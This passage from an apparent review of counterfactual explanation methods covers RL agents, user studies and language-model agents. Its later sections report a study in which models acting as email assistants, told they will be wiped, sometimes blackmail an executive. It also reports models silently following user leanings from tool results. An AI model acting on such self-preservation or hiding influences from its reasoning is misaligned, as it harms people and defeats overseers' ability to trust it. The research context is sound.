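FAX may also benefit from using the same state editor as the benchmark. If FAX reports that the agent moves left once the iron is gone, the evaluator can propose that same edit and predict "left". In a separate experiment on tabular data about people, Kim and colleagues gave such copied tests less than a third of the normal weight, but they describe no similar discount for Crafter. They also did not give an unchecked system the same number of extra queries to the policy.

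In the experiment on tables, a language model without any tools scored 0.74, more than FAX's 0.70, when it explained classifiers that predict diabetes, reoffending and credit risk. Guessing would score about 0.5. The language model could infer much of the classifiers' behaviour from what it already knew about these subjects. Kim and colleagues then removed the most important feature from each classifier and retrained it. FAX scored 0.71 on the new classifiers, while the model without tools fell to 0.68 in the paper's text but 0.60 in its tables. The Crafter policies have unusual rewards so that a model can't infer them from general knowledge of the game.

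### Are state edits "inherently faithful"?

FAX checks its claims only with state edits and counterfactuals, which Kim and colleagues call "inherently faithful". They mean that running the policy shows whether the central claim is true, which is that the policy chooses action a in the edited state s′ (π(s′) = a).

This is the same guarantee as validity, which an adversarial example also has. Kim and colleagues accept that a valid counterfactual does not prove a unique cause or a stable rule, and say that FAX should treat the result as inconclusive if an edit is impossible or changes several meaningful things at once. But the language model has to detect such problems itself, because the editor changes the policy's input directly without checking whether the new state could occur in the game.

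One of the benchmark's questions is whether the agent would make another wooden pickaxe if its current one disappeared, which never happens in Crafter. The policy's input also includes a record of past achievements, so unless the edit changes that record too, the input describes a player who has made a pickaxe but does not have one. This combination never occurred in training, so Hase and colleagues' argument applies, and the policy's response may depend more on accidents of training than on what it learned about pickaxes.

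The benchmark has the same weakness as the checks, since it also uses edited states to decide which predictions are correct. An explanation can earn credit for describing how the policy responds to situations that never occur. The example edit in the evaluator's instructions also turns a map square into grass and sets the player's wood to six at the same time, so if the action changed, nobody could tell which edit was responsible.

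Edits that create impossible states can still be informative, as the motionless opponent in Pong was, but they need controls. If the agent changes its action when its pickaxe vanishes, the tester could make its sword vanish instead. If both edits have the same effect, the agent is probably reacting to the inconsistent input. Testing the explanation on states from other recorded games would be safer for predicting ordinary play.

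### Why the tests disagree

Different measures of faithfulness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares eight measures for explanations that score or select input features. Some test whether the scores predict how the output changes, some test whether removing the selected features changes the output, and others test whether those features are enough to preserve the output.

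In one example, a model has four features and an output of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table shows how three explanations score.

| Explanation | Top two features | Error in predicted effects (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| Y | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
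| Z | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each measure. Explanation X gives the exact effect of removing each feature on its own, but it ranks last on the other two measures because removing feature 3 or 4 alone has little effect, while removing both lowers the output by 19. Similarly, if two ghosts each block the same corridor, removing only one leaves it blocked.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that none of these measures is uniquely correct. "Faithful" means accurate, but a list of important features could mean that the output depends on those features, that they are enough to produce it, or that each has an effect of a certain size. Which of these claims to test has to depend on what the explanation is for.

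They illustrate this with the notices that American lenders must send to rejected applicants. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together, while late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. A method based on Shapley values gives each factor in the pair 2 of the 4 points, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either factor in the pair would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason in the notice. Splitting the points avoids counting the joint effect twice, but it may not help an applicant who wants to know what to fix.

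Their analysis does not cover counterfactuals, which are more specific because they name both a change and a resulting action. "Without the ghost, it would have turned right" means that the turn depended on the ghost, not that a ghost is always enough to cause a turn, so adding ghosts elsewhere cannot refute it. But if a viewer takes it as a general rule about the agent, the flip rate across many states is the relevant test.

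### Scoring explanations by repair

*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring whether explanations help someone repair a faulty agent, to avoid having to choose a definition of faithfulness. The benchmark, EvalXRL, is still a plan and has no results yet.

In the plan, a language model that writes code receives a deliberately broken agent and one explanation method. It can apply the method repeatedly, run experiments, change the code and retrain the agent. The benchmark then calculates

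repair score = (P_repaired − P_broken) / (P_clean − P_broken)

where each P is the performance of one version of the agent, and "clean" means the version without the fault. The result is limited to the range from 0 to 1. The proposed faults include an agent that gives too little weight to future rewards, a cooling controller whose temperature sensor reads 5°C too high, and another controller that trained on summer weather but has to work in winter.

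The coding model may find a fault without any explanation, so the benchmark subtracts the score the model achieves with no explanation method. A separate run gives the model a plain description of the fault, which should show roughly how much a perfect diagnosis would help. Rachum and colleagues expect at least one method to make repairs worse by drawing attention to a true but irrelevant symptom. A counterfactual that exploits a quirk of the network could do this, since it might lead the coding model to try to fix the quirk when the real fault is in the reward.

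A method could still score well for the wrong reasons. The coding model may recognise a common bug from its training data, or retrain the agent successfully without understanding what was wrong. Clearer documentation may also raise a method's score, and explanations that help a language model may not help a person. Repair also does not directly test whether an explanation is true. A correct account of how a cooling controller responds to electricity prices would add nothing to the score if the fault were in the controller's temperature sensor.

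## Do counterfactual explanations help people understand agents?

The tests described so far query the policy and involve no people. Counterfactual methods are meant for people, but few researchers check whether anyone learns from them. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which only 7 per cent of papers proposing a counterfactual method included any user evaluation. Studies with agents have found large, small and no gains in understanding, and the size of the gain has had little relation to how often the explanations were true.

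### Finding the agent that cannot see its cannon

Olson and colleagues first tested whether their generated frames looked real. Thirty people with no expertise in machine learning played Space Invaders for five minutes and then rated 30 images from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real frames averaged 4.97, generated frames 4.00, and frames from a stripped-down version of the generator 1.93. The difference between real and generated frames was not statistically significant, but at almost one point it is too large to call the two equivalent.

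The main study had 60 participants and two agents with almost equal scores, one of which could not see its own laser cannon. Participants watched a video of each agent, then said which one had a malfunction and which object it could not see (the aliens, the shots, the cannon or the barriers). Next they went through 20 explanations, ten for each agent, and noted which objects the agent seemed to pay attention to. After their notes were tallied in a chart, they answered the two questions again.

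Half the participants saw generated frames, and the other half saw real frames from a store of 25 million. The real frame for each query state was the one closest to it in the agent's internal representation, among frames in which the agent had taken a different action.

| | Generated: before | Generated: after | Real frames: before | Real frames: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the flawed agent | 57% | 90% | 63% | 47% |
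| Chose the wrong agent | 33% | 7% | 30% | 30% |
| Could not tell | 10% | 3% | 7% | 23% |
| Also named the flaw | 0% | 60% | 0% | 17% |

The generated frames clearly helped, but the real ones did not, even though they were perfectly realistic. Someone who guessed both answers would be right 12.5 per cent of the time, so 17 per cent is barely better than guessing. Olson and colleagues conclude that giving no explanation is better than giving a bad one, but the fall from 63 to 47 per cent could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). The number of wrong choices stayed at nine, while the number of people who couldn't tell rose from two to seven. The real frames seem to have made people less sure without leading more of them to the wrong agent.

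Like the reachable states in the bike-sharing scheme, the real frames often differed from the query state in many ways. Even the closest of 25 million frames sometimes had many more aliens than the query state or came from a restarted game. One agent could not see its own cannon, and participants were looking for this flaw. In one of these frames, the cannon had moved, which hid the flaw.

### Why mostly false captions could still help

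When Huber and colleagues later tested Olson and colleagues' method on the same two agents, the agents took the action in the caption for fewer than one in five of the generated frames. How could such images raise the success rate to 90 per cent?

Participants only needed to notice that the flawed agent's cannon never moves in the generated frames, which doesn't depend on the captions. The encoder has to drop only information that would reveal the agent's next action, so the generator tends to redraw objects associated with the agent's choices. This pattern can be accurate across ten images even if most of them wouldn't change the agent's action. But it is only an association, so an object that accompanies the agent's choices without influencing them could also change in the images.

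The study also had a confound. The generator's training includes a weight, λ, on the term that removes information about the action from the encoder's code, and a higher λ produces larger changes in the images. Olson and colleagues set λ to 50 for most of their agents but to 100 for the flawed one, so that the changes would be easy to see. The higher setting can't explain why the cannon stayed still, but it made everything around the cannon change more, which probably made the motionless cannon easier to notice.

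Nobody knows how participants would have done if both agents had used the same λ. With λ at 50, the flawed agent's images might have changed so little that a motionless cannon would not have been evidence of the flaw. With λ at 100, the normal agent's cannon might have moved more, making the task even easier. In practice, a developer who suspects a fault would have to choose λ without knowing which agent has it.

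The comparison with real frames was also uneven. For the generated frames, Olson and colleagues chose the target action that required the largest change in the compressed internal code, because other actions often left the image unchanged. For the real frames, they chose the action with the closest match, because more distant matches looked nothing like the query state. This showed each method at its best, but it meant that the two groups saw explanations of different actions.

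Besides the two frames, each explanation included an image that highlighted the differences between them. When people rated which part had helped them with a generated frame, the most common answer was "mostly highlights". Several credited the chart at the end. The group with real frames also had highlights and a chart, so these aids were not enough by themselves, but the 90 per cent figure reflects the frames, highlights and chart together.

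### Recognising what an agent is after

In a preregistered study, meaning that they published their plan in advance, Huber and colleagues set participants a harder task than spotting an object that never changes. Participants saw five important moments from the play of each of the three Pac-Man agents with different rewards, along with the action the agent chose. One group saw only these frames. The other two groups also had a slider under each frame that blended it into a counterfactual, made by Olson and colleagues' method (CSE) for one group and by GANterfactual-RL for the other.

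For each agent, participants chose up to two objects as the most important to its strategy. They earned a point if they chose only the object that the agent's reward emphasised, or that object and Pac-Man. The maximum score was 3.

| Group | People analysed | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No counterfactuals | 30 | 0.80 |
| CSE | 28 | 1.18 |
| GANterfactual-RL | 23 | 1.65 |

The GANterfactual-RL group scored significantly higher than the group without counterfactuals (p = 0.001) and the CSE group (p = 0.038). The benefit of CSE is less certain. Huber and colleagues had expected its false captions to mislead people, so they tested only whether the CSE group scored lower than the group without counterfactuals. A test for a higher score would have given a p-value of about 0.05.

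The rules for excluding people probably favoured the counterfactuals a little. Each group began with 30 people, and Huber and colleagues removed those who gave nonsensical answers, finished far too quickly or never looked at a counterfactual. The last rule could remove inattentive people only from the two groups that were given counterfactuals. The GANterfactual-RL group lost seven people and the group without counterfactuals lost nobody.

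Even so, the images probably conveyed something about the individual agents. The right answer was different for each agent, so anyone who gave the same answer three times could score no more than 1. An average of 1.65 means many participants told the agents apart.

However, they only recognised the agent's reward, which is a rough guide to what its decisions depend on. Each generator learned from frames of one agent's play, so its images may show what is usually on screen when that agent makes a particular choice. If ghosts move or vanish in many of the pictures, a viewer will answer "ghosts" and earn the point, even though the change in any one picture often would not have altered the agent's action.

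The gain in understanding did not help people choose between agents. In a second task, participants saw the agents in pairs and decided which one should play for them, either to score more points or to survive longer. No group did significantly better than another. Huber and colleagues suggest that the task also requires knowledge of the game. The agent rewarded for staying alive lasted about nine times as long as the standard agent but scored less than half as many points, because the standard agent hunted blue ghosts. A participant could recognise the agent rewarded for staying alive and still pick it to score points, reasonably but wrongly assuming that a longer game earns more.

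In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023), participants did better than chance on a similar task. The explanations showed what would have happened if the agent had taken a different action. They worked best when combined with a breakdown of the agent's expected reward by source. When participants saw moments chosen by how frequently they occurred, neither type of explanation alone reliably helped them do better than chance, so the choice of moments can matter as much as the explanation.

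### Predicting actions and diagnosing failures

Gajcin and Dusparic tested participants more directly in their dragon world. For each of two agents, participants studied ten states. Each state was shown with the agent's action and two counterfactual states, one in which the agent would chop and one in which it would shoot. Participants then predicted the agent's action in ten new states without explanations. Of 153 recruits, 121 passed the attention checks.

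The 63 people who saw RACCER's reachable states predicted 76 per cent of the actions correctly, and the 58 who saw GANterfactual-RL's states predicted 71 per cent. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0185) but amounts to only about one more correct answer in 20, even though RACCER's states were always valid and GANterfactual-RL's often were not. The study also had no group without counterfactuals. People may have learned most of what they knew from the rules of the game and the ten examples of the agent's choices, in which case neither method may have helped much.

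Once again, participants were poor at choosing between agents. One agent took long, low-cost routes around walls, while the other chopped through them to save time. Participants were asked which agent to use for low cost or for speed. The RACCER group was right 53 per cent of the time and the GANterfactual-RL group 59 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The two groups did not differ significantly.

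True explanations sometimes bring no measurable benefit. *ACTER* looks for a different sequence of past actions that would have prevented a crash on a simulated highway, and it keeps only sequences that work in the simulator. In its user study, 60 people saw ten crashes with explanations. Half were told which past action to change and what to do instead, while the other half were told only which action to change. In nine new crashes, the two groups found the crucial action about equally often (43 and 42 per cent of cases), but worked out how to prevent the crash in only 17 and 18.5 per cent. The paper suggests that following a chain of events is harder than comparing two images, and that counterfactuals alone may not be enough for people without experience of such agents.

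The largest gain came from the images that Singh and colleagues generate with their reverse world model. Seventy people watched a robot fail to make coffee in a game-like kitchen and tried to identify what had gone wrong by picking one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it. A random guess would be right one time in 16. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 of the 70 also saw a generated image beside each snapshot.

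| Change to the kitchen | Correct without generated images | Correct with generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Essential object moved | 33% | 86% |
| Essential object removed | 42% | 84% |
| Essential object blocked | 27% | 62% |
| Non-essential object removed | 3% | 27% |
| All four | 27% | 65% |

The images also made the task feel easier without making it take longer. But the task suited the images unusually well, because each agent had trained in one unchanging kitchen. Participants could find the answer by comparing the generated picture of that kitchen with the altered one. A photograph of the original kitchen might have helped just as much, even though it contains no information about the policy, but the study did not test this.

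People can learn the most from an explanation when the missing object was not needed for the coffee, since the agent then depended on something people would not expect. Only one of the 33 people without generated images worked it out, fewer than would by guessing, presumably because most people assume that a robot fails when it lacks something it needs. Ten of the 37 people with generated images found the answer, which is a large improvement, but most of them still missed it.

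### Closest or most plausible?

Much of the work on counterfactuals assumes that realistic ones are better for people. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, tested this with a game in which people run a zoo for aliens. In each of 12 rounds, players chose how many leaves of each of five plants to feed the aliens, and the pack grew or shrank. After every second round, one group saw the choice closest to their own that would have given a better result, while the other saw the closest such choice that appeared in the model's training data, which was the study's definition of plausible.

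The closest counterfactuals helped players more than the plausible ones, contrary to what Kuhl and colleagues expected. Among the 74 people they analysed, the 40 who saw the closest counterfactuals had significantly larger packs in the last two rounds than the 34 who saw plausible ones. One possible reason is that the plausible suggestions were further from what the player had just done and so took more effort to understand. Another is that players knew nothing about alien diets, so it meant little to them that a suggestion was typical.

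The result does not show that the closest counterfactual is best for explaining agents. The study involved no agent. The players chose every move, and a fixed decision tree predicted how the pack would grow. The inputs were five small whole numbers, so the smallest possible change was one leaf, which any player could see. In a game frame, the closest counterfactual is often an invisible change to thousands of pixels.

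The players with larger packs were also no better at naming the plants that mattered. The growth rate depended on three of the five plants, and both groups sorted about three of the five correctly, compared with the two and a half expected from guessing. A close counterfactual may work mainly as an instruction for the next move ("two more leaves of this one"), which a player can follow without learning the rule behind it.

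Röber and colleagues asked 236 people to estimate house prices with the help of an AI model. Some participants saw a single counterfactual, which was one altered house that would have changed the model's estimate, and others saw a range of values for each feature. Participants who saw ranges made significantly better estimates than those who had no explanation, but participants who saw single counterfactuals did not (p = 0.08). The difference between the two kinds of explanation was not significant, so the advantage of ranges is tentative. When participants later had to predict the model's own estimate, no group did better than the rest.

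Ranges would still be worth trying with agents, because a range covers more cases than a single counterfactual. The imagined Pac-Man agent turns right only when a ghost is exactly seven squares away. An explanation that had to give the whole range of distances at which it turns right would reveal this quirk, which a single counterfactual would hide.

In a pilot study with 20 people, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that people preferred the counterfactual closest to the original input in only 64 per cent of cases. These preferences don't show whether counterfactual explanations help people understand agents.

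### The feeling of understanding

Asking people whether an explanation helped them is quicker than testing them, but their answers are unreliable. People who saw *ACTER*'s counterfactuals were more confident that they understood the agent but performed no better. In Huber and colleagues' study, people understood the agents better with GANterfactual-RL but were no more satisfied than people without counterfactuals. Kuhl and colleagues' two groups performed differently but gave similar ratings. Satisfaction clearly rose along with performance only in Singh and colleagues' study. Trust in the system also rose there, which may not be a benefit, because the agent had gone wrong in all four scenarios.

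Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, examined in more detail how people's sense of understanding an agent relates to their actual understanding. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each with a different goal: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as fast as possible. One hundred people saw explanations of the agents' decisions and chose which of the four goals each agent was pursuing, so a guess would be right 25 per cent of the time. The study tested four explanation methods, none of which was counterfactual.

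The table gives the share of correct answers overall, how many answers people gave with confidence, how many of those were correct, and how well people felt they understood the explanations, rated from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Correct | Confident answers | Correct when confident | Felt understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Summary of the rewards the agent expects | 35% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
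| Description of the next action in words | 29% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Map of the pixels that influence the action | 23% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but they answered correctly little more than half as often with the description. Confident answers were somewhat more accurate than hesitant ones when people had the video, but people who were "very confident" with the description were right 21 per cent of the time, slightly below chance. Across the study, accuracy was weakly related to confidence and unrelated to how well people felt they understood.

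Towers and colleagues acknowledge that the survey had no attention checks after its opening questions, and that some participants found the explanations confusing. Counterfactuals might also affect people differently from the explanations in the survey, but the *ACTER* results suggest that they can produce the same false confidence. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that ratings measure only what people think of an explanation, and that researchers should also give participants a task with a checkable answer.

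### What success with people says about the model

Even a good task does not measure faithfulness directly, because a user study measures the combined effect of the explanation, the reader and the task. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers should separate faithfulness from the other qualities they want in an explanation and treat it as a matter of degree. According to the summary of their position in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026), plausibility is how far an explanation convinces a reader, and only faithfulness can be assessed without human judgement.

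If people do badly in a user study, we learn almost nothing about whether the explanations were faithful. *ACTER*'s alternative actions would have prevented the crashes in the simulator, but its participants still could not prevent new ones. A counterfactual made of invisible noise would do even worse in a user study, even though the noise would change the agent's action.

Success is more informative, provided the study scores people against what the agent actually does and includes a group without explanations. It would also help to include a group that sees explanations made for a different agent. If those people did just as well, they must have learned about the game from the images, or looked harder because of them, and the success would not be evidence that explanations help people understand the policy. None of the studies above included such a group.

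A study with all these controls could show that a set of explanations carries information about an agent, but not that any particular caption is true, as the 90 per cent success rate with Olson and colleagues' images demonstrates. Verifying a caption requires running the image through the policy.

Accurate predictions would not show that people have learned the agent's real reasons. Someone who believes that the Pong agent follows the ball, when it really follows its opponent's paddle, will still predict nearly all of its moves in ordinary games. An explanation that taught people this mistake would score very well unless the researchers included games in which the opponent stands still. In the only study here that asked people to predict an agent's actions, Gajcin and Dusparic picked 20 informative states from each agent's own play and split them at random into examples and test questions.

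## Do the same doubts apply to agents built on language models?

An agent built on a language model takes in text, such as a user's request, its developer's instructions and the results of tools like a web search. Before acting, it usually writes reasoning, which becomes part of its input. A counterfactual can therefore edit the prompt, a reasoning step or a tool result. A reader can see which words changed, so text has no close equivalent of faint noise along the walls of a maze. But a visible edit can still change the agent's behaviour for a reason other than the obvious one.

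Language models normally pick each word at random according to a set of probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different actions. If an agent deletes a file in half of its runs, one run before an edit and one run after it will disagree half the time, even if the edit does nothing. The effect of an edit is therefore a change in how often a behaviour occurs:

effect = (share of runs with the behaviour after the edit) − (share before it)

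This estimate is noisy too. Suppose the true rate is 50 per cent and there are 30 runs before the edit and 30 after. An edit that has no effect will still appear to shift the rate by more than 15 percentage points about a quarter of the time, but by 50 points or more less than once in 5,000 comparisons.

### Editing the prompt

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system that runs such experiments automatically. It gives a model tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, picks out unexpected behaviour, writes a yes-or-no question to detect it, and tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, CHIVE collects new responses, and another model uses the same question to count how often the behaviour occurs.

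In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). Gemma wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the true range is 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and left the arithmetic alone. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the mistake, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. These extra names make it much more convincing that the names' meaning caused the mistake, because the results would probably not have divided so neatly by meaning if the first one had been a quirk of two particular words.

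In another case, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma used a tool to request the goals of the channel "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. Changing the default stopped the behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues turn the experiments into claims that a particular edit changes the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They discard the claims in between, so sampling noise will rarely put a claim in the wrong group. The false claims are still plausible, because the investigator thought those edits worth testing.

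A large change can also be real but uninformative. For example, the main character of a generated story may change from "Sarah" to "Anna" after trivial rewording. This resembles an adversarial flip, since the output changes but nobody learns a reason that applies elsewhere. Karvonen and colleagues use three filters against such cases:

- A language model rates how concrete the proposed cause is, and vague associations are dropped.
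- An agent carries out the edit again from a description of its purpose, such as "change the athlete to a musician", without copying the exact wording. The effect has to reappear.
- A language model flags edits that changed more than one thing.

The second and third filters each kept about 90 per cent of the claims they checked, so most effects with a concrete cause did not depend on one exact wording. This is a much better result than the image methods achieved, probably because the investigator proposes meaningful edits instead of searching for the smallest change that works. But the filtered data can't be used to measure how often language models respond to meaningless changes, because the filters are designed to remove those cases.

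Karvonen and colleagues tested whether Claude Opus 4.8 could find the cause without running the edit. They gave it the original conversation and a claim, and asked how likely the claim was to be true. They then added tools that read the model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. One tool answers questions about the activations, another describes them in words, and the third breaks them into labelled features. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Opus scored 0.814 without tools and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them.

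The tools often detected both the edited feature and the behaviour but hardly ever the connection between them. The verbal descriptions stated the connection for only 0.6 per cent of the true claims. In the Twitch case, these descriptions mentioned famous streamers, which led Opus to conclude wrongly that the default setting didn't matter. All three tools only read activations, so the result does not cover methods that change them.

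### Counterfactuals that models write about themselves

A user can also ask a model what would have changed its answer. This takes little effort, but the model has to predict its own behaviour, and it may be no better at this than another model. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would affect their own responses, and the models improved, but a different model trained on the same data did equally well.

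Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested these self-written counterfactuals on seven language models. The models judged whether a person earned over $50,000, whether a house cost over $1.5 million and whether a patient had heart disease, using two to four facts in each case. They then wrote a changed version of the facts that would have led them to the opposite answer. Mayne and colleagues had already run every model on every possible combination of facts, so they knew the nearest counterfactual exactly. They could therefore calculate

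excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, nearest counterfactual)

where d runs from 0 to 1, the full span of the data. The table compares an open request for a counterfactual with a request for the smallest change that would work. The last column is for OpenAI's o3.

| Request | Average validity, income data | Found the nearest counterfactual, all data | Excess distance of o3's valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
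| Any counterfactual | 97% | 2.9% | 0.16 to 0.50 |
| The smallest change | 36% | 14.9% | 0.01 to 0.02 |

The open request produced true but uninformative statements. When asked to describe a house it would price above $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house in the data in 46 per cent of cases, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of floors, bedrooms and bathrooms. Anyone could have guessed that this would change the answer. The description reflects general knowledge about expensive houses more than the point at which o3's own answer changes. Image generators that draw a typical example of the target class have a similar fault.

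When asked for the smallest change that would alter their answers, the models usually made a false claim, because their edits were too small to change the answer. Randomness doesn't explain these failures. When Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91 per cent of its failed counterfactuals failed under every wording.

All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and larger models do better on at least part of the task. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families to edit each text so that the model's own classification of it would change. Some texts were film reviews, and others were pairs of sentences where the model had to say whether one followed from the other. Each doubling of model size raised the share of successful edits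 by about 12 percentage points. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model succeeded 4 per cent of the time and the largest 89 per cent.

This is compatible with what Mayne and colleagues found. Replacing "dull" and "predictable" with "engaging" and "enjoyable" is a small edit to a review, but it may move the review far past the point where the model's verdict changes. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the text stayed the same. They could not measure the distance to the nearest counterfactual, because nobody can list every possible review.

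They also tried asking each model to name the words behind its classification before editing them. The edits then left more of the text intact in most comparisons and overlapped more with the words that people had marked as important. The paper concludes that these edits are less faithful, but its tables don't clearly show this. The success rate averaged 63 per cent over all models and both tasks, compared with 62 per cent for a plain request, though it fell for the three largest Qwen models on both tasks. Either way, the edits looked considerably more like human explanations but were no more reliable.

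### Editing the reasoning

Written reasoning appears to show why an agent acted, and one can test this by changing a step and letting the agent continue. Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, did so with an agent based on GPT-4o. A second model rewrote the first step of the agent's reasoning to contradict the original, and the agent then carried on from the altered step. Its final answer stayed essentially the same in 92 per cent of general knowledge questions, 96 per cent of science questions and 20 per cent of mathematics questions. (The paper describes 500 queries but also an audit of 30 reasoning traces, so it is unclear how many cases these figures represent.)

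Khanzadeh concludes that outside mathematics the agent's reasoning is largely "Reasoning Theater". But the paper reports that the agent often noticed the contradiction in a later step and returned to its original view. In one case the altered step denied that humans cause climate change, and the final answer hardly differed from the original. An agent that catches a planted falsehood is using its reasoning, at least in that run. The similar answer shows only that the agent did not depend on the altered step.

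Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested whether such edits fail because the model would never have written them. They call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced it at that point in its reasoning, and off-policy otherwise. In their main scenario, a model acts as a company's email assistant and learns that an executive plans to wipe it that afternoon and is having an affair. Four open models sometimes responded with blackmail.

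Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into the model's reasoning that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Some were off-policy, meaning they were handwritten or came from a different model or from the same model in another context. For the on-policy version, the researchers had the model generate many possible next sentences and chose ones with the intended meaning. The off-policy sentences had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail, while the on-policy ones had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated it.

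The immediate reactions to the sentences differed less:

| Inserted sentence | No reaction | Acknowledged, same plan | Changed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 25% | 11% | 65% |
| From another model | 26% | 10% | 64% |
| From the same model, other context | 28% | 10% | 62% |
| Resampled at that point | 11% | 21% | 67% |

Changing a plan doesn't always improve it. After the handwritten sentence "But wait, is this really the right approach?", one model's reasoning shifted from the executive's passcode to his affair.

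Part of the advantage of resampling may come from the content of the sentences. The handwritten examples are generic ("Actually, I'm not sure about this"), while a resampled sentence may respond to the idea just before it ("However, that's speculative"). A handwritten sentence tailored to its context might also work better than a generic one. Macar and colleagues partly tested this by letting an agent choose sentences with the help of the model's own word probabilities, but the chosen sentences still had less effect than resampled ones.

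In this experiment, sentences the model would not have written changed the outcome too rarely, whereas in image-based agents an input unlike anything in training often flips the action too easily. A crude edit to reasoning can therefore make a real influence look like none, which is a reason to doubt Khanzadeh's stronger conclusion.

The pattern depends on the task. In mathematics problems, handwritten sentences drew no immediate reaction only 9 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for resampled ones. This fits Khanzadeh's finding that mathematical answers usually changed. The pattern also depends on how a system uses its reasoning. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) studies a robot policy that writes out its reasoning before moving. Swapping one object for another in that reasoning lowered the robot's success rate by 21 points. When the instruction contained the swap instead,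 inserting the correct reasoning recovered 48 points of the lost success.

Deleting a sentence has its own difficulty, because the model may make the same point again later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning, and then measured

importance = D_KL(outcomes without the idea ‖ outcomes with the sentence)

Statements such as "My primary goal is survival" disappeared after one to four attempts, and their importance was close to zero. Sentences that set out a plan mattered more. So the statements about survival may not explain the blackmail. The threat of being wiped could still have mattered, since it was still in the prompt.

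Some influences on a model's answer are spread across its reasoning rather than contained in any one sentence. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion, and selected reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then added increasingly long portions of that reasoning to a prompt without the hint. The longer the portion, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had biased many small choices in the reasoning, including how often the model stopped to reconsider. Editing single sentences would miss most of the hint's effect, but removing the hint from the prompt would reveal it.

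### Editing a tool result

It also matters where in the text the information appears. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 models questions on which people disagree, along with material that revealed the user's leanings. For example, a question about resettling refugees might come with signs that the user is conservative. The same words appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. Gema and colleagues counted only cases where the model had taken no firm position without the material, and calculated

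unrecorded adoption = (share of answers that follow the preference) × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the decision to follow it)

If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning says so in a fifth of those, unrecorded adoption is 40 per cent. Unrecorded adoption was higher for tool results than for user messages in all 15 models. Among answers that followed the preference, the share whose reasoning stated the decision was 8 percentage points lower for tool results in one model and 77 points lower in another.

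An investigator who reads an agent's reasoning to decide what to edit will therefore tend to overlook tool results. It is safer to edit tool results whether or not the reasoning mentions them. The experiment was simpler than real use, because the researchers wrote the tool call and the model only continued from it.

Researchers can also limit edits to a few settings with clear meanings. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) does this for an agent that runs a mobile network. It uses 300 pairs of requests, and the two requests in each pair differ only in settings such as the number of users or the rule for sharing capacity, so it is clear what each edit changed.

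### Scenarios tuned to produce a behaviour

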